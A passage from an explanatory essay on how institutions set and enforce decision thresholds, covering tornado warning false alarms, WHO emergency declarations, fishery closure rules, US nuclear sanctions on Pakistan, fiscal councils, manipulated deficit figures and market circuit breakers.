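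Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, or more warnings to improve detection. Forecasters have since accepted less detection in exchange for fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they adopted "a higher threshold for warning", and now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

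A laboratory experiment can vary false alarms alone. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, gave students the road-salting task and a computerised aid that advised them each night whether to salt. This time the penalty for an untreated freeze was $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20 per cent chance of freezing. The aid advised salting at 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc's dissertation reports the full results for the 354 participants left after exclusions. The missed freezes and the cost of obeying the aid in the table are calculated from the dissertation's figures.

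| Aid advises salting at | Times advised | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always obeying | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that participants acted as people without advice would have. Compliance was lowest at the two extremes. Students trusted the aid most when it gave the fewest false alarms, although that advice was the most expensive to follow and did not change what they did. Among students who received only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality.

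Telling participants the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20 per cent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and significantly improved their decisions. In an earlier experiment, LeClerc explained to some participants how the aid calculated its advice and to others why following it would work out better in the long run, but neither group trusted the aid more or performed better. The participants were students, mostly about 19 years old, playing for a few dollars, so the effects may not be the same size in a town under a tornado warning.

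Surveys of people who have lived through warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornado events or warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. The published coefficient implies that the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms almost never happened in their area, and respondents' impressions of the ratio did not predict whether they acted.

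It is unclear how a ratio that people do not notice could discourage them from heeding warnings. They may have learned from neighbours or broadcasters to ignore warnings, without counting false alarms themselves. But with only 17 events in the sample, some other difference between the counties could also explain the result. The response rate was 11 per cent, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

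Lim and colleagues found no such effect in about 4,000 responses to four online surveys in twelve south-eastern states in 2016. The actual false-alarm ratio averaged about 88 per cent, while respondents put it at 39 per cent. The actual ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, but 44 per cent said they would be more critical of them. People were reporting their own behaviour, sometimes long after the event. The surveys also cover a region where most warnings are already false, so they are weak evidence about places where false alarms are rare.

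The casualty figures and the experiment together make a moderate cry-wolf effect likely, and the surveys leave its size open. A rule's writers can allow for it. Let F be the harm that a false alarm does to later compliance, in the same units as C and L. Acting then costs C, plus F if the alarm is false, and the rule becomes

p > (C + F)/(L + F)

With C at 1, L at 20 and F at 1, the threshold rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Missed warnings also damage trust, as Lim and colleagues note, citing work by Joseph Ripberger and others, and adding a penalty for them lowers the threshold again. Nobody has measured F well, so a long record of false alarms is a reason to look for a cheaper response or publish the probability with the warning before raising the threshold. Ugarov (2023) estimates that warnings stated as probabilities would reduce both tornado deaths and the total cost of sheltering.

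### The institution that raises the alarm

An institution that declares an emergency risks its own reputation, which may influence where it sets the threshold in practice. The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced criticism for both false alarms and missed warnings. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of outside experts. WHO declared one on 25 April 2009, after a new strain of influenza, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, the highest of its six influenza phases. This second declaration brought several European governments' vaccine contracts into effect.

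The threshold for the top phase was sustained spread in at least two of WHO's regions, regardless of severity. The virus met that threshold, but most people who caught it had a mild illness, and governments were left with vaccine they did not need. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and other health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The declaration was correct by WHO's indicator, but its critics were judging it by how many people died. Trainor and colleagues found similar disagreement about what counts as a false alarm for tornadoes. Some 41 per cent of their respondents understood the term as a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35 per cent as a warning issued without just cause.

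In March 2011, a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, published a draft report that defended WHO against the charge of overstating the threat (CIDRAP News, *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*, 2011). It found "no evidence of malfeasance" (Infection Control Today, *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*). But according to Medical Xpress (2011), the draft also called the definition of a pandemic and its phases "needlessly complex". It criticised WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and for handling possible conflicts of interest poorly, since some advisers had ties to drug companies. WHO submitted the final report to its member states that May as *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

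Five years after the influenza declarations, WHO was late to declare an emergency over Ebola. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. In 2015 a panel appointed by WHO and chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded that the delay was unjustifiable. It found that warnings from experienced staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them, and that WHO lacked a culture of quick decisions. It also noted that countries had little incentive to report outbreaks openly, because other countries might respond with bans on travel and trade.

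There is little evidence that the criticism of 2009 made WHO hesitate in 2014, although commentators have often suggested it and the order of events fits. In internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015, officials worried that declaring an emergency over Ebola would anger the affected governments, hurt their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Those worries would have favoured delay even without the 2009 influenza pandemic. WHO had also declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, three months before the Ebola declaration, so it had not become unwilling to declare emergencies in general. Establishing the link would require testimony or documents showing that the people who delayed had 2009 in mind.

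The regulations had only one level of emergency, which left a choice between declaring too early and issuing no formal warning. The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate level that would alert other countries sooner. Member states instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", through amendments in force since September 2025. It applies to a communicable disease that already counts as an international emergency. The disease must also have spread widely across several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must require a stronger coordinated response as well. The highest alarm now depends on consequences as well as spread, which addresses one complaint from 2009. The change does less about the delay in 2014, which occurred before the first level was declared.

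### Testing a threshold before adopting it

A tornado service can learn from hundreds of warnings a year, but a fisheries ministry may get to use its closure rule only once, so it needs to estimate beforehand how often the rule would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

The chances of a false alarm and a missed warning can be calculated for a single year. Suppose the cod rule from the first section closes the fishery when the estimated stock is below 100,000 tonnes, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 20 per cent of the true stock. If the true stock is 120,000 tonnes, the rule will still close the fishery about 20 per cent of the time, which is a false alarm. If the true stock is 80,000 tonnes, the rule will fail to close it about 11 per cent of the time, which is a missed warning. Raising the threshold to 110,000 tonnes cuts the chance of a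 missed warning to 3 per cent but increases the chance of a false alarm to 34 per cent.

This leaves out what happens over time. A missed closure leaves fewer fish to breed, which makes the next year's decision harder. Errors can also repeat, as they did when scientists overestimated northern cod for much of the 1980s, and boats can catch more than their quota. Fisheries scientists therefore use management strategy evaluation, which simulates the fish, the survey, the rule and the fleet together:

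1. A model of the "true" stock produces a year of growth, breeding and natural deaths.
2. A simulated survey measures the stock with realistic errors, and a simulated assessment turns the results into an estimate.
3. The proposed rule uses that estimate alone to set the catch or close the fishery.
4. A simulated fleet goes fishing and may exceed its quota. Its catch comes out of the true stock, and the next year begins.

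The scientists simulate several decades of this loop hundreds or thousands of times, then repeat the runs with different assumptions about unknowns, such as how many young fish survive. They compare rules by how often the stock falls to a dangerous level, how much the fleet catches and how sharply catches change from year to year. Managers choose among the rules after seeing these results. In 2011, the countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna adopted a catch rule tested this way.

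The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* describes constant rules, which allow the same catch whatever the state of the stock, and sliding rules, which reduce the catch gradually as the stock declines. It cites a comparison of rules for Pacific tuna by Berger and colleagues (2012), in which sliding rules generally left more fish in the sea for only slightly lower annual catches. Sliding rules that allowed larger catches from a healthy stock typically needed harsher cuts once it declined. Managers therefore have to set a threshold that suits the catches they allow in ordinary years.

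Somebody still has to decide how much risk of collapse is acceptable, and the simulations cover only the dangers the modellers thought of. Modellers also commonly assume that managers will obey the rule. In *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues (2016) found provisions restricting the direct link between the indicator and the response in all six cases they examined. They also note that managers have revised such rules during crises. Modellers can include overrides by having the simulated minister ignore, say, one closure in four. If the stock then collapses, the ministry knows that its threshold leaves no room for an override.

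## Deciding who declares that the trigger has fired

The cod rule requires a closure once the spawning stock falls below 100,000 tonnes, but it doesn't specify who decides that this has happened. If the minister decides, the minister can avoid the closure without openly breaking the rule, by finding that the stock is still above the threshold. If the survey estimate is 90,000 tonnes, with a standard error of 20 per cent, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the true stock is above 100,000 tonnes, so a minister who wants to avoid a closure can call the estimate inconclusive. A scientist whose career doesn't depend on the fleet has less reason to do so.

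### American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme

During the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan military and economic aid, largely because Pakistan was supporting the Afghan resistance to Soviet occupation. Pakistan was also working towards a nuclear weapon. Congress responded with the Pressler amendment, which President Reagan signed into law on 8 August 1985. It barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan in any fiscal year unless the president certified in writing that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

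Aid would stop unless the president signed a certification, but his Afghan policy depended on that aid. Reagan (1986), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, certified both points in a single sentence on 27 October. The following week, a newspaper reported that Pakistan was making dramatic progress towards a weapon, citing intelligence that officials considered reliable (The Black Vault reproduces the report from a released CIA file).

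By July 1987 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, believed that Pakistan had already crossed an American "red line" on enriching uranium. According to summaries in a University of Maryland archive, he thought the president's credibility required cutting off aid. That November he wrote to Reagan about the secretary of state's recommendation to certify Pakistan again (Adelman 1987, *Certification on Pakistan*). In January 1988 Reagan also waived two other laws that would have ended the aid because of Pakistan's nuclear activities. The White House (1988) said a cutoff would damage American strategic interests and probably not achieve what the laws' sponsors wanted.

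The certifications continued until October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could no longer give one. Most aid stopped, and Pakistan did not receive 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered, as Pressler reminded the Senate in the Congressional Record (1995).

None of this proves that any certification was false. Pakistan may have come close to a weapon in 1986 without possessing one, and enriching uranium beyond the red line did not by itself breach the Pressler condition. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that the amendment favoured continued aid, and notes that only one of the two certifications was factual, while the other was a matter of judgement. The timing of the cutoff is also ambiguous, because by October 1990 Pakistan's programme had advanced, but Soviet troops had also been out of Afghanistan for more than a year, so the aid mattered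 less to Washington. Still, the law left presidents to interpret uncertain intelligence, and for five years they settled on the interpretation that kept the aid going.

The Glenn amendment was triggered by an event that needed much less interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* describes the 1994 version, which required sanctions on any country that detonated a nuclear device, unless it had already done so before 1967. The president still made the determination, but he could not waive the sanctions on his own authority, and he could delay them only once, for up to 30 days of congressional session. India announced nuclear tests on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton signed the determination on 13 May. Pakistan announced its first tests on 28 May, and he signed again on 30 May. He did not use the delay either time, even though no president had invoked the law before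 and the agencies had no regulations for carrying it out.

Congress soon began to undo the sanctions. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and American farmers needed government export credit to take part in its mid-July auction. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* reports that the Senate voted 98 to 0 for an exemption, without the usual committee review. The exemption became law on 14 July, the day before the auction closed. In October Congress let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, including the Pressler amendment's, but not those on military aid and sales. In October 1999 it made the waiver power permanent and extended it to the military sanctions, which left Pakistan better off under American nuclear law than at any time since 1990. The Arms Control Association attributes the retreat to farm and business interests,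 the growing influence of Indian-Americans and a change in strategic priorities after the Cold War.

Comparing the two laws doesn't isolate the effect of who decides, because the president made the determination under both. The laws differed in how much room he had for interpretation. Once both governments had announced their nuclear tests, he had almost none, and he ordered sanctions within two days. People who objected to the sanctions had to go to Congress and win votes in public. Under the Pressler amendment, a favourable reading of the intelligence was enough, so nobody needed a vote. Taking the determination away from an interested party should have a similar effect to making the facts obvious, because those who want an override would have to ask for it openly.

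### Scientific advice and catch limits

Fisheries offer a closer comparison, because the European Union (EU) and the United States give scientists different powers over the same kind of decision. In the EU, fisheries ministers set total allowable catches, the legal limits on how much of each stock boats may take in a year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends a maximum for each stock. Ministers may set the limit higher, though a few narrower rules, such as one on Baltic herring, constrain them.

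In the United States, eight regional councils, whose members include fishermen, recommend catch limits for federal waters. Since Congress amended the fisheries law in 2006, a council may set its annual limit below the level its scientific committee recommends but not above it, even if most council members think the scientists are too pessimistic.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 EU catch limits from 2001 to 2015 with the scientific advice. About seven in ten exceeded it. The total excess averaged 471,490 tonnes a year, or 20 per cent of the advised catch. Ministers exceeded the advice about as often in 2015 as in 2001, but the excess fell from 33 per cent to 7 per cent.

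The excess was larger where the advice called for deeper cuts. Spain and Portugal, which would have had to make the deepest cuts, received limits 37 per cent above the advice. Across member states, the size of the advised cuts accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the excess. Carpenter and colleagues explain that a cut hurts a minister's own fishing industry in the same year. They quote John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, who said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". The average excess was also higher, at 24 per cent, where countries outside the EU held a large share of the stock, as they do for mackerel.

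Ministers have since moved much closer to the advice. *Taking stock 2024* (2024), a report by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, found that catch limits set by the EU alone or shared with the United Kingdom were on average 20 per cent above the advice in 2020 and 3 per cent below it in 2024. But in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) judged that 31 of 79 limits negotiated by the UK for 2026 were in line with the advice, down from 36 a year earlier.

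| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| EU and shared EU–UK limits above advice (ClientEarth) | 71% in 2016, 48% in 2020 | 24% in 2024 |
| Share of the total permitted tonnage under those limits (ClientEarth) | 51% in 2016, 14% in 2020 | 6% in 2024 |
| EU-only limits above advice (ClientEarth) | 55% in 2020 | 10% in 2024 |
| Shared EU–UK limits above advice (ClientEarth) | 46% in 2021 | 32% in 2024 |
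| UK-negotiated limits in line with advice (Gilmour and Bell) | 34% in 2020, 46% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |

The British assessment is stricter than ClientEarth's, partly because ClientEarth treats a limit within 2.5 per cent of the advice as following it. Under the British assessment, a limit for a stock that straddles several management areas can also fail because catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years, or because the countries fishing the stock have not agreed how to share it. Of the 79 limits for 2026, 46 failed. Gilmour and Bell list 18 that failed on such grounds, so negotiators set somewhat more than a third of the 79 too high. The British government told Parliament in December 2025 that it had accepted limits above the headline advice for 18 stocks in its talks with the EU.

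Negotiators can also accept the scientists' number but apply it using an optimistic estimate of their own. ICES advised that commercial fishermen and anglers together should take no more than 3,310 tonnes of pollack from waters west and south of Britain in 2026. The negotiators allowed 993 tonnes for anglers and gave commercial boats the remaining 2,317, matching the advised total. But anglers had recently been catching about 1,559 tonnes a year, and Gilmour and Bell found no evidence that new controls would reduce their catch to 993. They therefore counted the limits as above the advice.

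Ministers depart from the advice more often when it is based on limited data. In ClientEarth's analysis, 80 per cent of the 2024 limits for stocks that ICES had fully assessed followed the advice, compared with 56 per cent for stocks where ICES had to give precautionary advice based on limited data. Limited data make advice easier to dispute, but bycatch is probably part of the reason too. Boats catch many of these stocks while fishing for something else, and a strict limit on them can also stop the main fishery. Ministers exceeded the advice for 46 per cent of such bycatch stocks, compared with 9 per cent of target stocks.

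American results are better than the EU's. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* lists 23 of the 372 stocks with a known status, or 6 per cent, as subject to overfishing, meaning that boats are taking them faster than the rate that gives the largest long-term catch. New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) gave 30 of 317, or 9 per cent. By a similar definition, the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) puts overfishing in the EU's north-east Atlantic waters at 67.5 per cent of assessed stocks in 2003 and 31 per cent in 2024. It also gives 20 per cent for 2023 across a wider area, so the recent trend is uncertain.

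The binding limit cannot explain the whole gap. The European figure covers 60 fully assessed stocks, whereas NOAA Fisheries judges many American stocks by comparing the catch with a limit, and another 150 American stocks have no known status. American law also requires a plan to rebuild any overfished stock, and corrective measures when boats exceed the annual limit. Most importantly, an American council usually manages fish that stay in American waters, while European ministers bargain with one another and then with neighbouring countries. Sharing stocks seems to matter a great deal, because in 2024 ministers exceeded the advice three times as often for stocks shared with the United Kingdom as for those the EU manages alone. The record for stocks the EU manages alone also improved sharply after a 2013 reform set a 2020 deadline for ending overfishing, even though there was no general transfer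 of power to scientists.

A binding determination also needs someone to act on it. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) reports that NOAA Fisheries failed to issue the rules needed to close one fishery on time. For nearly a month, boats kept overfishing a stock that had been in poor condition for decades.

### Fiscal councils

Finance ministries face a similar temptation when they forecast. A government plans its budget before it knows the year's revenue and spending, so whether the plan meets a deficit limit depends on a forecast, and official forecasts tend to be optimistic. Many countries have therefore set up a fiscal council, a publicly funded body outside the finance ministry. These councils produce or check the forecasts, or report on whether the government is keeping its fiscal rules, but most can only advise.

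Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, built the first international dataset of fiscal councils and compared it with countries' fiscal records. They found stronger budget balances and better forecasts where councils were independent from politics, helped make or publicly assessed forecasts, had a formal duty to monitor fiscal rules, and had a strong presence in public debate. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) used a later edition of the data in *Independent Fiscal Councils: Recent Trends and Performance*. They found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with fiscal rules, though they call the evidence tentative.

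Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2019), in *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?*, examined compliance in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments stayed within their own numerical limits about half the time, and more often where an independent body monitored or enforced the rule. Căpraru, Georgescu and Sprincean (2022) also report better fiscal results in EU countries with independent fiscal institutions.

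Selection could explain much of this pattern. A government that already intends to control its deficit has little to fear from a council and may create one to show that intention. Other governments set up councils during a debt crisis, when lenders are forcing them to cut spending anyway. In both cases the budget would have improved without the council. Statistical methods can control for fixed differences between countries, such as a long tradition of thrift, but they cannot easily control for a change in a government's priorities that led to both the council and the cuts.

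European law partly addresses this selection problem. After the euro crisis, new rules required euro-area countries to have an independent body monitor their fiscal rules, including countries that might not have chosen one. But the same rules tightened fiscal policy in other ways, and each government still decided how much money, staff and access to give its council. Debrun and Kinda's results depend on those features, so selection may now affect how good a country's council is rather than whether it has one.

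The evidence on forecasts is more convincing than the evidence on deficits. A council that writes the forecast, or publishes a critique of it, directly affects its accuracy, whereas a deficit also depends on elections, interest rates and the economy. More accurate forecasts are useful in themselves, because they make judgments about whether a trigger has fired more reliable. Whether the government then carries out the response is less certain, and no study has cleanly separated the effect of the council from the effect of the politics that created it.

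### What independence consists of

A government can control a legally independent body in several ways, the most visible being appointments. In Britain, the finance minister chooses the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the country's fiscal council, but needs the consent of a parliamentary committee. The American fishery councils appoint the members of the scientific committees whose advice binds them, which weakens an otherwise strong arrangement. Long fixed terms and protection against dismissal help, because a member who needs reappointment next year has a reason to please whoever decides on it.

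A government can weaken a fiscal council just as effectively by controlling its funding. Hungary's first council criticised the government's plans in 2010, and parliament then removed its funding and staff. A new constitution gave its replacement a veto over the national budget, making it, on paper, one of the most powerful in the world. But the heads of the central bank and the state audit office hold two of its three seats, and it has no large staff of its own to challenge the government's figures. Multi-year funding that the finance ministry cannot cut alone would protect a council better than a veto it lacks the means to use.

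The body also needs access to the data. The OBR has a legal right to any government information it reasonably requires. In Canada, many departments refused in 2012 to give the Parliamentary Budget Officer details of their spending cuts, and he took the dispute to court. For the cod rule, the scientific committee should therefore receive the survey results and landing records directly, without waiting for the ministry to release them.

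It must also be able to publish when it chooses, even if the government would rather it didn't. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Government bond prices fell sharply within days. A law passed in 2024 now requires the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government announces major measures without asking for one. Adelman, by contrast, sent his warnings about Pakistan to the president in confidential memoranda, so Congress could not weigh them against the certification.

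The last element is the power to bind. A body whose finding is only advice can still make an override embarrassing, as ICES does each year. Several EU countries go further and require the government to accept the fiscal council's assessment or explain publicly why it disagrees. An American scientific committee has more power still, because its figure is a legal ceiling. How much power to give a body should depend on the other elements, since binding power makes the body more rewarding to capture. If the fishing industry could choose the cod committee's members, a binding finding might do more harm than advice that the minister could reject.

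### The objection that nobody elected them

Closing a fishery or cutting public spending takes income from particular people, who cannot vote a scientific committee or a fiscal council out of office, so critics object that such bodies lack the legitimacy to make these decisions. Their members may also care too much about their own subject. A fisheries scientist loses nothing when an unnecessary closure ruins a port, so giving such bodies the decision may replace a bias towards delay with one towards caution.

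The usual reply is that elected politicians have already set the rule, and the independent body only determines whether its condition has been met. A legislature chooses the 100,000-tonne threshold and the closure, and can change both. The committee reports only whether the stock has crossed the threshold. American fisheries work broadly this way. Scientists limit the total catch, but the councils decide how to divide it among groups of fishermen, and Congress can amend the law. Fiscal councils leave taxes and spending to elected governments for the same reason.

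This answers most of the objection, but establishing the fact can still involve political choices. If the estimate is 105,000 tonnes and the margin of error is wide, the committee has to decide how much risk of a mistake to accept, which depends partly on how much a port's income matters compared with the fish. The legislature can settle this in advance, for instance by requiring a closure whenever there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the stock is below the threshold. The committee then only has to estimate that chance, and voters can hold politicians responsible for choosing 30 per cent.

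Some determinations require a judgement that facts alone cannot settle. The second half of the Pressler certification, that American aid would make a Pakistani bomb less likely, was a judgement about foreign policy, and an elected president was the right person to make it. Whether Pakistan possessed a device was a factual question, and Congress could have asked the intelligence agencies to answer it in a report sent to the president and the relevant committees on the same day. If they found that it did, the president could still have argued openly for continuing the aid.

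## Protecting the measure from gaming and redefinition

An independent committee can only report what the indicator shows, and people may interfere with the indicator as it nears the threshold. Those who want to avoid the mandated response may manipulate the reported number, which then tends to stop just short of the threshold while related figures keep getting worse. Those whom the response would hurt may act before it comes, so the number is accurate but moves faster as it nears the threshold. Those bound by the rule may also change the threshold or definition just as the old one is about to apply.

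### Bending the reported number

The Stability and Growth Pact limits euro-area governments' budget deficits to 3 per cent of GDP. Governments send the European Commission their budget forecasts every year, so a government over the limit can either cut spending or forecast that the deficit will soon shrink. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, compared such forecasts with what happened, mainly in 17 European countries up to 2011. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5 per cent of GDP one year ahead and by 2.4 per cent three years ahead. For each additional point of deficit, governments forecast 0.47 points more improvement over the following year but achieved only 0.17.

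Before the financial crisis, euro-area governments only once forecast a deficit above the limit of 3 per cent of GDP two years ahead. Their actual deficits showed no similar drop-off at the limit, and exceeded it more often than those of European countries outside the euro. Once a euro-area government was over the limit, its forecasts were more over-optimistic than those of non-euro governments with deficits above 3 per cent, by about 1.7 per cent of GDP at one year and more than 2 per cent at two years. The non-euro governments are a useful comparison because they faced no sanctions and little embarrassment for exceeding the limit.

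These larger figures are less reliable than the pattern before the crisis. The 2009 recession hit several euro countries especially hard, which would make their forecasts look worse. When Frankel and Schreger allow for euro governments becoming more optimistic as their deficits grow, whether above or below the 3 per cent limit, the separate effect of exceeding the limit is no longer statistically significant. Euro governments with large deficits clearly made unrealistic forecasts, but it is harder to show how much of the bias came from the limit itself.

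Governments can also bend figures for years that are already over. A government that spends more than it raises must borrow the difference, so its debt should grow by roughly the size of its deficit. Economists call any discrepancy a stock-flow adjustment:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

Suppose a government borrows €1 billion and puts it into a loss-making state railway. If it records the payment as a purchase of shares that will earn a market return, the deficit does not change, but debt rises by €1 billion. Under accounting rules, a payment that covers recurring losses counts as spending, but outsiders find it hard to check whether a payment does so.

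von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, used this discrepancy to look for hidden deficits in the 15 countries that made up the EU until its enlargement in 2004. Between 1980 and 1997 the adjustments had almost no correlation with reported deficits (−0.03). Between 1998 and 2003, with the pact in force, the correlation was −0.53, so lower reported deficits went with larger unexplained increases in debt. In their main regression for the later period, each additional point of adjustment went with a deficit 0.25 points lower. The substitution was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when cutting it hurts most.

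Some adjustments have legitimate causes. Finland's debt in 2003 was 64 per cent of GDP higher than its past deficits implied, partly because it had used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt. Exchange rates and the timing of payments also create discrepancies, but these should mostly cancel out over time. The main result held when von Hagen and Wolff excluded Finland, Greece and several other countries. This result cannot prove what any one government intended, but a general change in accounting habits just as the pact took effect is unlikely to be a coincidence.

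### Greece's 2009 deficit

Greece changed its deficit figures far more than other EU countries did. In October 2009 it sent two different sets of figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, one before and one after an election and change of government. The second set raised the 2008 deficit from the 5.0 per cent of GDP reported in April to 7.7 per cent, and more than tripled the planned deficit for 2009. The 2009 figure then rose three more times.

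| Date | Greece's 2009 deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (planned) | 3.7 |
| October 2009 (planned) | 12.5 |
| January 2010 | 12¾ |
| April 2010 | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | 15.4 |

The first two figures come from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the third from an EU Council decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the last two from the news agency MNI. In April 2010 Eurostat warned that its remaining questions might change the 2009 deficit by 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the actual change was 1.8 points.

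False statistics explain only part of the rise in Greece's deficit figure from 3.7 to 15.4 per cent. The European Commission also attributed the October increase to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year. The revision to the 2008 figure is better evidence of misreporting, because that year had ended before Greece reported the original figure. The Commission found that Greek authorities had submitted incorrect data and exchanged figures by telephone, sometimes without written records. The statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry.

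In 2004 Eurostat found that Greece had misreported its figures on 11 issues, and between 2005 and 2009 it publicly questioned the Greek data five times. But under European law, Eurostat depended on governments to cooperate in good faith and had no power to audit the accounts behind the statistics.

### Acting before the line

American money market funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and many investors treat their shares as cash. After a run on these funds in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, adopted a rule in 2014 that let a fund's board block withdrawals for up to ten business days or charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2 per cent if less than 30 per cent of the fund's assets were "weekly liquid assets", meaning assets it could turn into cash within a week. Funds that held mainly government debt were exempt. The others had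 to publish their percentage of weekly liquid assets daily, so investors could see when it was nearing 30 per cent.

Suppose a fund has 100 in assets, of which W are liquid, and meets withdrawals from the liquid part. Its liquid share falls to 30 per cent after withdrawals of

(W − 30)/0.7

Investors have to withdraw about 14 per cent of the fund before it reaches the line if W is 40, but only about 4 per cent if W is 33. Each withdrawal brings the remaining investors closer to a possible block, so a nervous investor does best to leave early. Federal Reserve economists published a model of such pre-emptive runs a few months before the SEC adopted the rule.

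In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 per cent of the money in the main group of affected institutional funds within two weeks. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Lei Li and colleagues, 2021) found faster outflows from funds whose liquid share was closer to the 30 per cent line. Those funds were also more likely to have to sell assets at a loss, so the threat of blocked withdrawals may not explain the whole difference. Some managers sold longer-term assets to keep their liquid share up, which left part of their emergency reserve unused. No fund blocked withdrawals, and the run eased after the Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending programme.

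In 2023 the SEC removed the power to block withdrawals in this way and ended the link between fees and the 30 per cent line. It also raised the minimum liquid share to 50 per cent. When withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of the fund in a day, institutional funds of the affected type must now charge departing investors for the cost of meeting them, unless that cost is negligible. This reduces the advantage of leaving first, because those who leave pay for losses they would otherwise impose on those who stay.

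Stock exchanges face a similar problem with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large move in prices. Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, saying it had done more harm than good and referring to a magnet effect.

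The American version halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, and closes the market for the day at 20 per cent. It halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC approved the arrangement permanently in 2022.

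The gap between the thresholds probably explains part of the contrast. After the initial halt, Chinese traders were 2 percentage points from a halt for the rest of the day, while American traders were 6 points from another short pause. But Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily in the United States.

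Early action can also help, as when American banks hold extra capital to stay away from the threshold for Prompt Corrective Action. Investors who flee a fund, however, push it towards its threshold. Before adopting a trigger, its writers should therefore ask who would lose from the response, and whether those people could escape by acting first in a way that makes the hazard worse.

### Moving the line

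In December 2012 the Federal Reserve said it would keep interest rates near zero at least while US unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, provided inflation stayed under control. It expected unemployment to fall that far around mid-2015. In August 2013 the Bank of England made a similar promise with a 7 per cent threshold, and thought unemployment would probably stay above it until 2016. Both central banks wanted to assure borrowers that rates would stay low for a long time.

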